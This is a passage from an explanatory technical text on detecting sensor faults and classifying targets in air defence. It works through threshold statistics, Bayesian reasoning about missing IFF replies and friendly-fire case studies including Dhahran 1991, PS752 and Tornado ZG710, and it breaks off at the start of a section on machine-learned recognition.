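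Raising the threshold is another way to reduce false alarms. A single check with a threshold of about 24 has the same one-in-a-million false-alarm rate as requiring three failures at a threshold of 6.63. The single check detects a sudden 200-metre error immediately, but takes an average of 34 checks to detect a constant 60-metre error. Designers can run both tests together, using the single check for large jumps and the three-failure test for moderate errors that persist.

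Any threshold for declaring a sensor faulty involves a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. A missed fault could lead the battery to fire at an airliner, and a false alarm could shut down a working radar while a missile approaches. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a decision about acceptable harm, like deciding how certain an attacker must be before attacking.

### Slow drift and shared errors

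Errors that grow slowly can pass the innovation test because the prediction follows them. Suppose the battery's command vehicle is parked and a fault makes the position reported by its navigation receiver drift by two metres every second. The software smooths the position by moving its estimate one-fifth of the way towards each new reading. The estimate falls behind the readings until the gap reaches ten metres. Each update then moves the estimate two metres, which matches the drift, so the gap stops growing.

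A ten-metre innovation scores 0.25 when the expected spread is 20 metres. Random noise then takes the score over 6.63 on about 2% of checks instead of the usual 1%, a difference no crew would notice. After ten minutes, the estimated position is wrong by 1.2 kilometres.

Averaging over a minute helps because random errors tend to cancel while the ten-metre gap remains. If the readings are independent, the average of 60 innovations has a variance of 400 / 60, and the score becomes 10² × 60 / 400 = 15, well above the threshold. By then the error has reached about 120 metres, so the longer test limits the error but does not prevent it.

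The same method doesn't work for a moving aircraft whose speed the software also estimates. The software can't distinguish a steady drift of two metres per second from two metres per second of extra speed, so it adds the drift to the estimated speed. The innovation then returns to around zero, and averaging it doesn't reveal the drift.

Comparing sensors can't reveal an error they share. If a faulty clock adds the same error e to two readings a and b, their difference is (a + e) − (b + e) = a − b, so the error cancels, however large it is, and the score stays normal. Adding more sensors that use the same clock doesn't help. To detect the error, the software needs a reference that doesn't depend on that clock.

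### Known references and satellite navigation

In a reference check, the software compares a sensor's measurement with a value already known from another source. A crew can put a radar reflector on a surveyed mast and confirm that the radar shows it in the right place. A friendly aircraft that reports its own position can also serve as a reference, and so can a runway, because departing aircraft should appear to come from it.

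Checking a sensor against a known reference can expose misalignment, constant bias and some shared errors. It misses faults that begin after the check or that do not affect the measurement of the reference. For example, a radar that locates a nearby mast accurately can still misplace distant aircraft. The reference may also be wrong. If someone has entered the mast's coordinates incorrectly, the crew will introduce an error into an accurate radar by adjusting it to match them.

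Satellite receivers use a mixture of these methods, known in aviation as integrity monitoring. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four signals always produce an answer, but there is no extra signal to check it against. With a fifth, the receiver can test whether all the signals fit one position, and with a sixth, it can leave out each satellite in turn and look for the one whose removal makes the others agree.

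The usual test adds up the squared misfits, each divided by its expected variance. The threshold depends on the number of satellites beyond four, so at the 1% level it is 6.63 for five satellites and 9.21 for six. (Aviation uses much stricter false-alarm rates.)

The receiver also calculates a protection level, which is a limit on the position error that could be present without triggering the test. It depends heavily on where the satellites are in the sky. If the protection level is 400 metres and the mission can tolerate an error of only 300, the position is not good enough to use, even though no alarm has gone off. This principle is useful for other sensors too, since passing a test provides little reassurance if the test couldn't have detected a dangerous error.

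Integrity monitoring of this kind mostly assumes that only one or a few satellites are wrong. If a false transmission replaces all the signals with a consistent set, they agree on a false position and the test passes. Ground stations at surveyed sites can also check the satellites and broadcast warnings, but they can't check the signals that reach a particular antenna. An inertial unit is more likely to reveal the deception, but only for a while. After ten minutes, the inertial unit in the earlier example has drifted too far to reveal a one-kilometre error in the satellite position.

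### Dhahran, 1991

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans and wounding 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. No Patriot missiles were launched against it, although Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries protecting the area's airfields and ports, was switched on and searching.

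*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part to predict a missile's position. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost roughly a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. The error grew for as long as the battery stayed on.

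The software ignored every echo outside the range gate, the small region that it searched at each new look. A timing error moved the gate away from the missile, and GAO calculated by how much:

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
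| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about five times the distance needed to lose the target.

GAO's explanation is incomplete, because if the software had made the same error in two successive times, the error would have cancelled when it subtracted one from the other. Presumably some calculations used the less precise conversion and others did not, but the GAO report doesn't cover this. The figures in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives for a Scud.

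Most of the checks described above would have passed. A self-test would have found no fault because no part was broken, and the converted time was plausible. An innovation test would have had no reading to score, because the software discarded the Scud's echo before comparing it with anything. Tracking a friendly aircraft might not have revealed the error either. The shift is proportional to speed, so after 100 hours an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would have been about 86 metres from its predicted position. If the gate was the same size for aircraft, the airliner would still have been inside it.

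Comparing the converted time with the original count could have revealed the error, because the count was correct and in the same computer. A limit on running time would have been cruder but sufficient. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The Army had two weeks' warning. Patriot was meant to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf it stayed in place and ran continuously. On February 11, the office in charge of the system received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials didn't do the calculation. They thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual. They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. Five days later, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how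 long that was.

The correction reached Dhahran on February 26, a day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape containing it arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24, but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape spent two days in transit within the country. Crews may have been reluctant to install a new version because doing so took the battery out of action for an hour or two. A restart without the new version would have been enough.

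The warning came from Israel because Israeli commanders used portable data recorders. Patriot had no internal recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

### Flight PS752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 soon after it took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport, killing all 176 people on board. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps operated the unit, a Tor-M1, which is a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq about four hours earlier and expected retaliation.

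Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that it had shot down Flight PS752. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), published by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, reports that the missile unit's crew failed to align it correctly with north after it moved to a new position. From then on, the unit displayed every object 107 degrees clockwise from its true direction. The airliner was approaching from the southeast, at 143 degrees, but appeared on the operator's screen in the west-southwest, at 250 degrees, as if it were heading towards Tehran from roughly the direction of Iraq.

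The aircraft took off at 06:12 Tehran time, and the operator detected it at 06:13:56. He tried to report it to the coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message didn't get through. He classified the target as a threat and, after waiting 20 seconds for an answer, fired at 06:14:41, although the rules forbade him to fire without an order from the centre. The first missile detonated near the aircraft at 06:14:59. He fired a second at 06:15:11, and the airliner crashed at 06:18:23.

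The Iranian report describes the misalignment as the first in a chain of four errors, followed by the failed message, the wrong identification and the unauthorised launch. It argues that the aircraft would have survived if any one of them had not occurred.

The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. Adding the 107-degree misalignment to the aircraft's true course of 309 degrees gives 56 degrees, but the report says the operator saw 52. The final report of March 2021 changed the misalignment to 105 degrees, which would give 54. These differences are too small to affect the explanation, but Iran hasn't published the recordings that might account for them.

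Several of the usual checks could not have exposed the error. The radar, display and missiles all worked, so they would probably have passed a self-test. Rotating the whole picture leaves each object's distance, speed and height unchanged, so a motion model fits the false track as well as the true one.

Comparing the unit's bearings with those of any correctly aligned radar would have exposed the misalignment at once. If two radars each measure direction to within one degree, a disagreement of 107 degrees scores 107² / 2, or about 5,700, against a threshold of 6.63. Janes (2020) noted that the coordination centre might have realised that the unit was misaligned if the operator's message had arrived, since the centre had just cleared the Ukrainian flight for departure. But that check depended on a radio link working while the operator was deciding whether to fire. The unit and the centre could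 have checked the alignment earlier by comparing their bearings to an ordinary aircraft.

The airport was another reference for checking the unit's alignment. FlightGlobal reported that the unit moved at 04:54 and that four flights took off between 05:00 and 05:39. On a misaligned display, each flight would have appeared to take off from somewhere other than the airport.

Iran stated in its final report that the unit spent most of that time on standby, until 06:07. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a government team with access to classified intelligence, found this hard to believe. Iran's own commanders had said that air-defence units were on the highest alert, with fingers "hovering over buttons to fire". The team concluded that the unit was probably operating throughout, and that its immediate command had missed many chances to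 notice the error. It acknowledged that if the radars were off, the misalignment would have been harder to detect.

The team accepted that the unit was probably misaligned, but questioned Iran's account of how this happened. Iran says that the unit moved only 100 metres. The team thought it would have driven that distance under its own power, and such systems do not normally need realignment after so short a move. A unit that travels switched off on a trailer can become misaligned and need realignment on arrival. This one reportedly arrived at around midnight, so it may have been misaligned for six hours, during which nine other flights left the airport. The team couldn't confirm this explanation either.

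It also argued that the misalignment should not have been enough to cause the attack. The error did not affect the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, and an airliner climbing after take-off doesn't behave much like an incoming cruise missile. It is not known how clearly the operator's display showed height. The Tor-M1 has a camera that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but Iran hasn't said whether anyone used it.

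The team found no evidence of jamming and thought the message more likely failed because the communications system was overloaded. A general fault should also have affected other units, but Iran had not reported that other units had problems.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board reached a similar view. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), the board's chair and its director of air investigations called the misalignment "a plausible explanation" but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They objected that the final report didn't explain how the misalignment occurred, what the crew did to check it or how well trained the operator was. The board also disagreed with Iran's investigators that military activities were outside the scope of a civil accident investigation.

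Ukraine's objections went further. Its accident investigation bureau, NBAAI, said in *Ukraine submitted comments to Draft Final Report on PS752 flight accident investigation* (2021) that it had sent Iran its comments and expected the final report to include them in full. The comments ran to more than 90 pages, according to UNIAN's *PS752 downing Kuleba slams Iran for manipulation in report*. After the final report appeared, Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba called the investigation biased and its evidence selective, and accused Iran of trying to hide the true causes. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official had already called Iran's 2020 account "not particularly credible" because the country had changed its story so often, according to SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*.

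Canada and Ukraine both lost citizens and have sought to hold Iran responsible, so neither is neutral. But Canada's team judged a misalignment likely even though Canada had little reason to support a technical explanation that partly excuses the operator, which makes the misalignment fairly credible. The evidence for its cause, its duration and the standby claim comes mainly from Iran. Iran also still holds the unit's recorders, which could settle much of this.

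Under either version, the crew could have checked the unit's heading before relying on it. If the unit had been operating for hours, they could have compared many departing flights with the map. If it came out of standby at 06:07, they had five minutes before PS752 took off, and checking the bearing of one surveyed landmark should take less than that. A specification can require this check after every move and restart, and require that the heading be treated as invalid until someone has done it.

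## Classifying a target when identifying information is missing

Once a faulty input has been found, the crew and the software still have to decide what each object is. Fallback classification means making that decision with the inputs that remain. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an awkward input to lose because the crew gets no reply whether the interrogator is broken or the aircraft is an enemy.

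### Missing readings and negative readings

If a camera has a clear view of the side of a lorry and finds no red cross, that negative reading is some evidence that the lorry is not an ambulance. If mud covers the lens, the camera would find no red cross even on an ambulance, so the reading is missing rather than negative and contains no information about the lorry.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) system can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly, so a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. How strongly a missing reply suggests a hostile aircraft depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply.

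Suppose the invented battery is following 100 tracks. Two are hostile and never answer IFF, and the other 98 are friendly. Normally 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, an average of 1.96 aircraft, so the probability that a silent track is hostile is 2 / (2 + 1.96), or 50.5%. If a fault leaves half of the friendly aircraft silent, that probability falls to 2 / (2 + 49), or 3.9%, even though a silent aircraft looks the same on the screen as before.

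Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answers in a form that is easier to extend:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if hostile) / P(evidence if friendly).

The odds before are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence points to "hostile". For silence it is 1 / 0.02 = 50 on a normal day and 1 / 0.5 = 2 during the fault. If the battery's own interrogator is dead, every aircraft is silent, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. Software that has detected this failure should leave IFF out of the calculation.

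A second piece of evidence can be added in the same way. If 90% of hostile tracks and 10% of friendly ones match an attacker's flight profile (its typical speed, height and heading), a match has a likelihood ratio of 9.

| Friendly aircraft that do not answer | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of "hostile" after silence | After silence and a matching profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 50.5% | 90% |
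| 50% | 2 | 3.9% | 27% |
| 100% (dead interrogator) | 1 | 2% | 16% |

A crew seldom knows for certain which row applies. If there is a 10% chance that the interrogator has failed and a 90% chance that it works normally, the expected share of friendly aircraft that are silent is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%. This fairly small doubt about the equipment lowers the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile from 50.5% to about 15%.

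The other tracks on the screen can help show whether the interrogator has failed. When the equipment works, only about 4% of tracks are silent, so three silent tracks in a row should occur about once in 16,000 times. Even if the crew had put the chance of a dead interrogator at only 1%, three silences in a row would raise it to more than 99%. This calculation assumes that the tracks are unrelated, but three attackers flying together would also be silent. Challenging an aircraft that the crew already knows is friendly is a better test.

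Multiplying the ratios for silence and flight profile also assumes independence, meaning that silent aircraft are no more likely than others on the same side to match the attacker's profile. That may be untrue, since a friendly jet with a failing electrical system could lose its transponder and also dive straight for the nearest runway. If 40% of silent friendly aircraft match the profile instead of 10%, the 90% in the table falls to 70% and the 27% falls to 8%.

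### How certain the battery must be

The attack threshold in the earlier formula, p > M / (L + M), depends on how the harm of a mistaken attack, M, compares with that of a missed attacker, L. If a mistaken attack is 50 times as bad as a missed attacker, the probability p must exceed 50/51, or about 98%.

None of the figures in the table reaches that threshold, which is 50 to 1 in odds. When IFF is working, silence and a matching profile give odds of about 9 to 1, so the battery needs another clue that is at least 5.4 times as common among hostile tracks as among friendly ones. A good camera picture might provide it. When half the friendly tracks are silent, the clue must be 136 times as common among hostile tracks, and few sensors can distinguish the two that well.

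The figure of 50 is a judgement about harm and can't be obtained by measurement. A specification could reasonably set different figures for different threats, since letting a reconnaissance drone through is less serious than letting a missile reach a barracks. The legal presumptions that apply in cases of doubt may forbid an attack even where the formula would support one. The calculation is also valid only if p is a real probability, and the score from a machine-learned recognition program may not be one.

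The formula compares firing now with never firing, but a crew can often wait. An aircraft 60 km away that flies at 250 metres per second needs four minutes to arrive. If the battery needs one minute to engage it, the crew has three minutes to look for more evidence. Waiting makes sense when the next observation could change the decision and will come before the attacker can do harm.

### Declining to classify

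A program that must label every track "friend" or "hostile" will label even those for which it has almost no evidence. Alternatively, the program can abstain, assigning no class when the evidence falls below a set level.

NATO and US forces use standard identities for tracks, including some for incomplete evidence. "Pending" means that nobody has evaluated the track yet, and "unknown" means that the evaluation didn't identify it. A "suspect" track may be hostile because of its behaviour, characteristics or origin, and an "assumed friend" may be friendly for the same kinds of reasons. The other identities are "friend", "neutral" and "hostile". None of these labels authorises an attack by itself, because that depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire.

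The invented battery could reserve "hostile" for tracks above 98% and use "suspect" for those between 50% and 98%. A silent aircraft with a matching profile would then be labeled "suspect" on a normal day and "unknown" during the fault. Once the fault was known, the software would have to recalculate every label it had already assigned.

When the system leaves a track unclassified, the crew has to investigate it. On a normal day about four tracks in 100 are silent, and a crew can investigate four. During the fault, 51 are silent. Investigating only those that match the attacker's profile cuts the number to about seven, but leaves out one hostile track in ten. The designer also has to specify what happens if nobody resolves an unknown track in time. If the label changes to "hostile" when a timer runs out, the system still classifies the track without enough evidence, only later.

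A system may need to leave an object's type undecided, as well as its identity. The US Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had firmly classified the aircraft as the wrong type of object.

### Tornado ZG710

At 02:48 local time on March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, the battery destroyed Tornado ZG710 over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The jet was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

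The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado, which had just started to descend and was at about 5,500 metres. Their display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

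Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. Classifying the aircraft as a missile also marked it as hostile. An unidentified aircraft may well be friendly, but a crew has little reason to think that a missile heading for its radar is.

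A further unanswered challenge added little, because the missing reply was already one of the criteria. A transponder that has failed will not answer a second challenge either, but a crew could easily mistake the repeated silence for confirmation. In the invented example, counting the silence twice multiplies the odds by 50 a second time and raises the probability from 90% to 99.8%, well over the threshold for an attack.

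The Tornado's transponder had failed silently. Ground crew had checked Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. A British missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft logged no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft, ZG710, answered any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had most likely lost power, and that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedures for returning without IFF only if they knew theirs was not working.

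The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. The lack of a direct link also left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace that headquarters could have sent.

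In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) observes that the battery relied on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. He doubts that the relay could have replaced a data link, because a spoken query to headquarters would probably have taken too long. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew who knew that the silent track was one of a pair, and that the other aircraft was answering IFF, would have had good reason to question the symbol.

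It is less clear how much the Mode 1 codes would have helped. The inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor, and McCarthy calls them a double-check on Mode 4. But if the power supply to the aircraft's IFF had failed, Mode 1 would probably have been silent too, and the second missing reply would have added no evidence about whether the aircraft was friendly. The codes would have saved the aircraft only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

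If the invented battery's table of required inputs had been used in this case, the interrogator could have passed its test, a recent reply from a known friend, because the fault was in the aircraft. The table would still have blocked a recommendation to attack, since it also requires current codes and a list of civilian flights. The block would have saved ZG710 if the crew had accepted it, but a crew who believed that a missile was a minute away might not have.

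According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats rather than learning to spot false alarms. If the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the first classification and the aircraft's destruction. The British summary says the crew had one minute to decide, so the two figures may measure different things.

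The inquiry named eight contributory factors and made 12 recommendations, five of which appear in the published summary. The recommendations include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace, because the approach procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added three more recommendations. One would have a control authority challenge every aircraft after take-off and confirm its reply. Another would modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning.

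These two measures make an aircraft's silence stronger evidence that it is hostile. Each friendly aircraft that turns back or reports its fault leaves one fewer silent friendly aircraft, which moves the battery from the second row of the earlier table towards the first. The published recommendations do not directly change Patriot's criteria, which Britain did not control. They are only for British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

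### Broad and narrow criteria

The inquiry argued that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria let Patriot batteries, which are deployed around the world, recognise many different missiles. McCarthy gives this as the likely reason for the breadth, though he too recommends narrowing the criteria to fit each theatre of war. Narrow criteria carry a risk because intelligence about an enemy's weapons can be wrong, and a crew whose software has no entry for a newly bought missile may be hit by it.

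In this example, the invented battery fires at every silent track that matches its criteria. The broad criteria match 90% of hostile tracks and 10% of friendly ones, as before, while a narrow set matches 70% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly ones. A missed attacker counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful attack as 50. The table lists the expected harm from each choice per 100 tracks.

| Rule | 2% of friends silent | 50% of friends silent |
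|---|---|---|
| Fire on broad criteria | 10 | 245 |
| Fire on narrow criteria | 1.6 | 25 |
| Never fire | 2 | 2 |

When the IFF system is working, the narrow criteria do best, although they miss three times as many attackers as the broad ones. During the fault, holding fire is better than using either set. Narrowing the criteria reduces the damage from a broken IFF system but does not make normal operation safe.

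The result depends on the figure of 50. On a normal day, the broad criteria do better if a wrongful attack is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one. Someone who expects a missile to kill a whole battery crew and a mistaken shot to hit an empty drone could therefore reasonably favour broad criteria. With half the friends silent, the break-even figure drops to about 0.09, and it is hard to imagine a crew that would give a wrongful attack so little weight.

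The Cove, writing for soldiers about to receive a similar air-defence system, says that keeping narrow criteria accurate takes constant monitoring and the help of the country's whole intelligence establishment. McCarthy notes that the Patriot crew could have entered tighter criteria by hand if headquarters had passed them on by voice. That would have been worth doing, but manual entry adds another chance of error, and the crew would need a way to check what they had typed.

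A designer can use different sets of criteria for different purposes. When a track meets the broad criteria, the software could label it "suspect" and draw the crew's attention to it, but recommend an attack only if the track also meets the narrow criteria.

### The F/A-18 and the Defense Science Board

A second Patriot battery shot down a US F/A-18 in April 2003, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third accident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

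The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three. According to its public summary, one of the two aircraft shot down had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The summary doesn't explain how that happened, and the full report is classified. The summary also cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

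The board's first complaint was that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it permanently. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply to Mode 4, a missing reply has a low likelihood ratio, and crews who treat it as strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile will overestimate the danger.

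The board also supplied something close to a real base rate. In 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio that the board rounded to 4,000 to 1. If the invented battery starts from odds of 1 to 4,000 instead of 1 to 49 and everything else stays the same, silence alone gives a probability of 1.2%. Silence and a matching profile give 10%, down from 90%. (The comparison is rough, because flights aren't tracks and the count of nine leaves out other kinds of missile.)

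With about 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken shootdown, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average. A test programme with a few thousand friendly tracks would probably not reveal an error that rare.

The board's second complaint was that Patriot, the radar aircraft known as AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that Patriot ran largely automatically and operators learned to trust its software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their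 skills in tracking aircraft had declined. The briefing also recommended that air-defence controllers be able to talk directly to aircraft.

Automation also helped Patriot batteries engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It therefore recommended specific changes rather than a slower system in general: repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more information and giving operators more control over major actions.

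An aircraft that follows a safe corridor at the right height is more likely to be friendly, so corridors provide evidence that does not depend on a transponder. But a battery like the one that shot down ZG710 could have made little use of this evidence unless its crew knew where the corridors were. Giving operators more control also does little when they lack information. The operators in that battery made the final decision, but they had hardly any information that the software lacked.

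CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three US F-15E fighters by mistake on March 2, while Iran was attacking. All six crew members survived, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Until investigators publish a finding, it is unclear whether missing IFF replies played any part.

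### Human identification and the 1994 Black Hawks

People can also misidentify a target when evidence is missing, although the board's call for more operator control assumes they can do better than software. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots were able to fly up to the helicopters to identify them, were in no hurry, and had orders to report anything unidentified.

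The pilots belonged to a coalition force that protected the Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, describes how the F-15s entered first each day to check that the airspace was clear. No other coalition aircraft was supposed to be there before them, but the Black Hawks were, and the crew of an AWACS aircraft knew it. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to AWACS, and nobody told them about the helicopters.

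They therefore began with a badly wrong base rate. If a pilot is sure that no friendly aircraft is in the area, he gives every contact a zero probability of being friendly. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can change that, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. The lead pilot told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, and acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

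The pilot had one sign from IFF that he was wrong. On the day of the shootdown, he reported that his first challenge had produced no Mode 1 reply but a positive Mode 4 reply. Nine days later, he testified that the Mode 4 reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. An encrypted reply is much stronger evidence than silence. If the equipment showed false replies from 1% of enemy aircraft and only half of friendly aircraft replied, a reply would still multiply the odds that an aircraft was friendly by 50. A pilot who accepts several silences and dismisses the one reply gives more weight to the weaker evidence.

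Nobody has fully explained the missing replies. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the helicopters for using the Mode 1 code meant for outside the zone. GAO disagreed, because with the settings the pilots described, they should have seen any Mode 1 reply to at least some of their challenges, whatever its code. The AWACS aircraft was receiving replies from the same helicopters at the time. Tests found no fault in the lead pilot's equipment that would have stopped it from working. The wingman's equipment could not display Mode 4 signals from a test set, though later laboratory tests found nothing that would have affected its performance. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other had been switched on, but investigators couldn't tell whether it had worked properly.

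With apparently no IFF reply, the pilots tried to identify the helicopters by sight, as their rules required. Each made a single pass. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and the wingman, who was farther away, for two or three. The investigation board concluded that they were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances involved. The pilots did not notice how the fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' stubby wings differed from the weapons on the wings of an Iraqi Hind helicopter. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag. If a brief look is almost as likely to lead a pilot to report a Hind when the helicopter is a Black Hawk as when it is a Hind, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and deserves hardly more weight than the lack of a reply to a broken interrogator.

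The wingman was supposed to provide a second opinion. When the lead pilot asked him for confirmation, he didn't say that he had not positively identified the helicopters. He should have answered "unknown", and nothing in the equipment prevented him from doing so. The lead pilot then fired at one helicopter and told the wingman to fire at the other.

Orders already required a pilot who intercepted an unidentified aircraft to report to an officer aboard the AWACS aircraft, who could stop an attack. The officials who ran the operation said they had designed the rule to slow such encounters down. They had repeated it about a week before April 14, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. Neither pilot followed it on April 14. GAO thought it was hard to predict whether a report would have changed the outcome, because the officer already knew of the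 intercept and did not intervene. He testified that he hadn't expected the pilots to fire so quickly.

The fighter pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters threatened nobody and were so slow that, according to the mission director, the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The force's commander suspected that the pilots rushed because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only previous air-to-air victory. Two F-16s were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later.

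An abstention rule for people therefore has to account for reluctance to voice doubt as well as the quality of the evidence. The wingman may have found it hard to admit doubt to his leader during an attack, and a report to AWACS could have ended both pilots' chance to shoot. A rule would depend less on someone volunteering a doubt if it required each pilot to state what he saw and treated anything short of a positive identification as a reason to stop.

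Commanders began making changes the next day. They tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, added the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. They also required spoken confirmation that every aircraft had passed a Mode 4 check before it entered the zone. Nine years later, after the loss of ZG710, the Royal Air Force's commander recommended much the same check.

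## How machine-learned recognition behaves when inputs are damaged or lost

Most recognition programs can't return "unknown", an answer the wingman over Iraq could have given. They assign every picture a type from a fixed list, even if the camera had mud on its lens. Small attack drones rely on such programs, and the invented battery could use one to check its radar detections by camera.

### From a picture to a score

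A learned recogniser is a network of simple calculations whose settings come from examples instead of rules that an engineer wrote. During training, a computer processes thousands of labelled pictures and adjusts the settings so that the correct label scores higher. The first layers of the network respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a turret. The result is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the picture. A last step turns the features into one raw score a for each type, and then into shares:

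share of type k = e^(a_k) / (e^(a_1) + e^(a_2) + … ).

If the raw scores are 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus", the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The shares add up to 100% (apart from rounding) whatever the picture contains, so a tractor has to be classified as a tank, a lorry or a bus. Even a black frame produces three shares, and one may be much larger than the others.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition (2025)* describes a process in which a detector picks out patches of the image and a classifier works only on those patches, so the classifier never scores a vehicle that the detector misses.

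### Early, midway and late fusion

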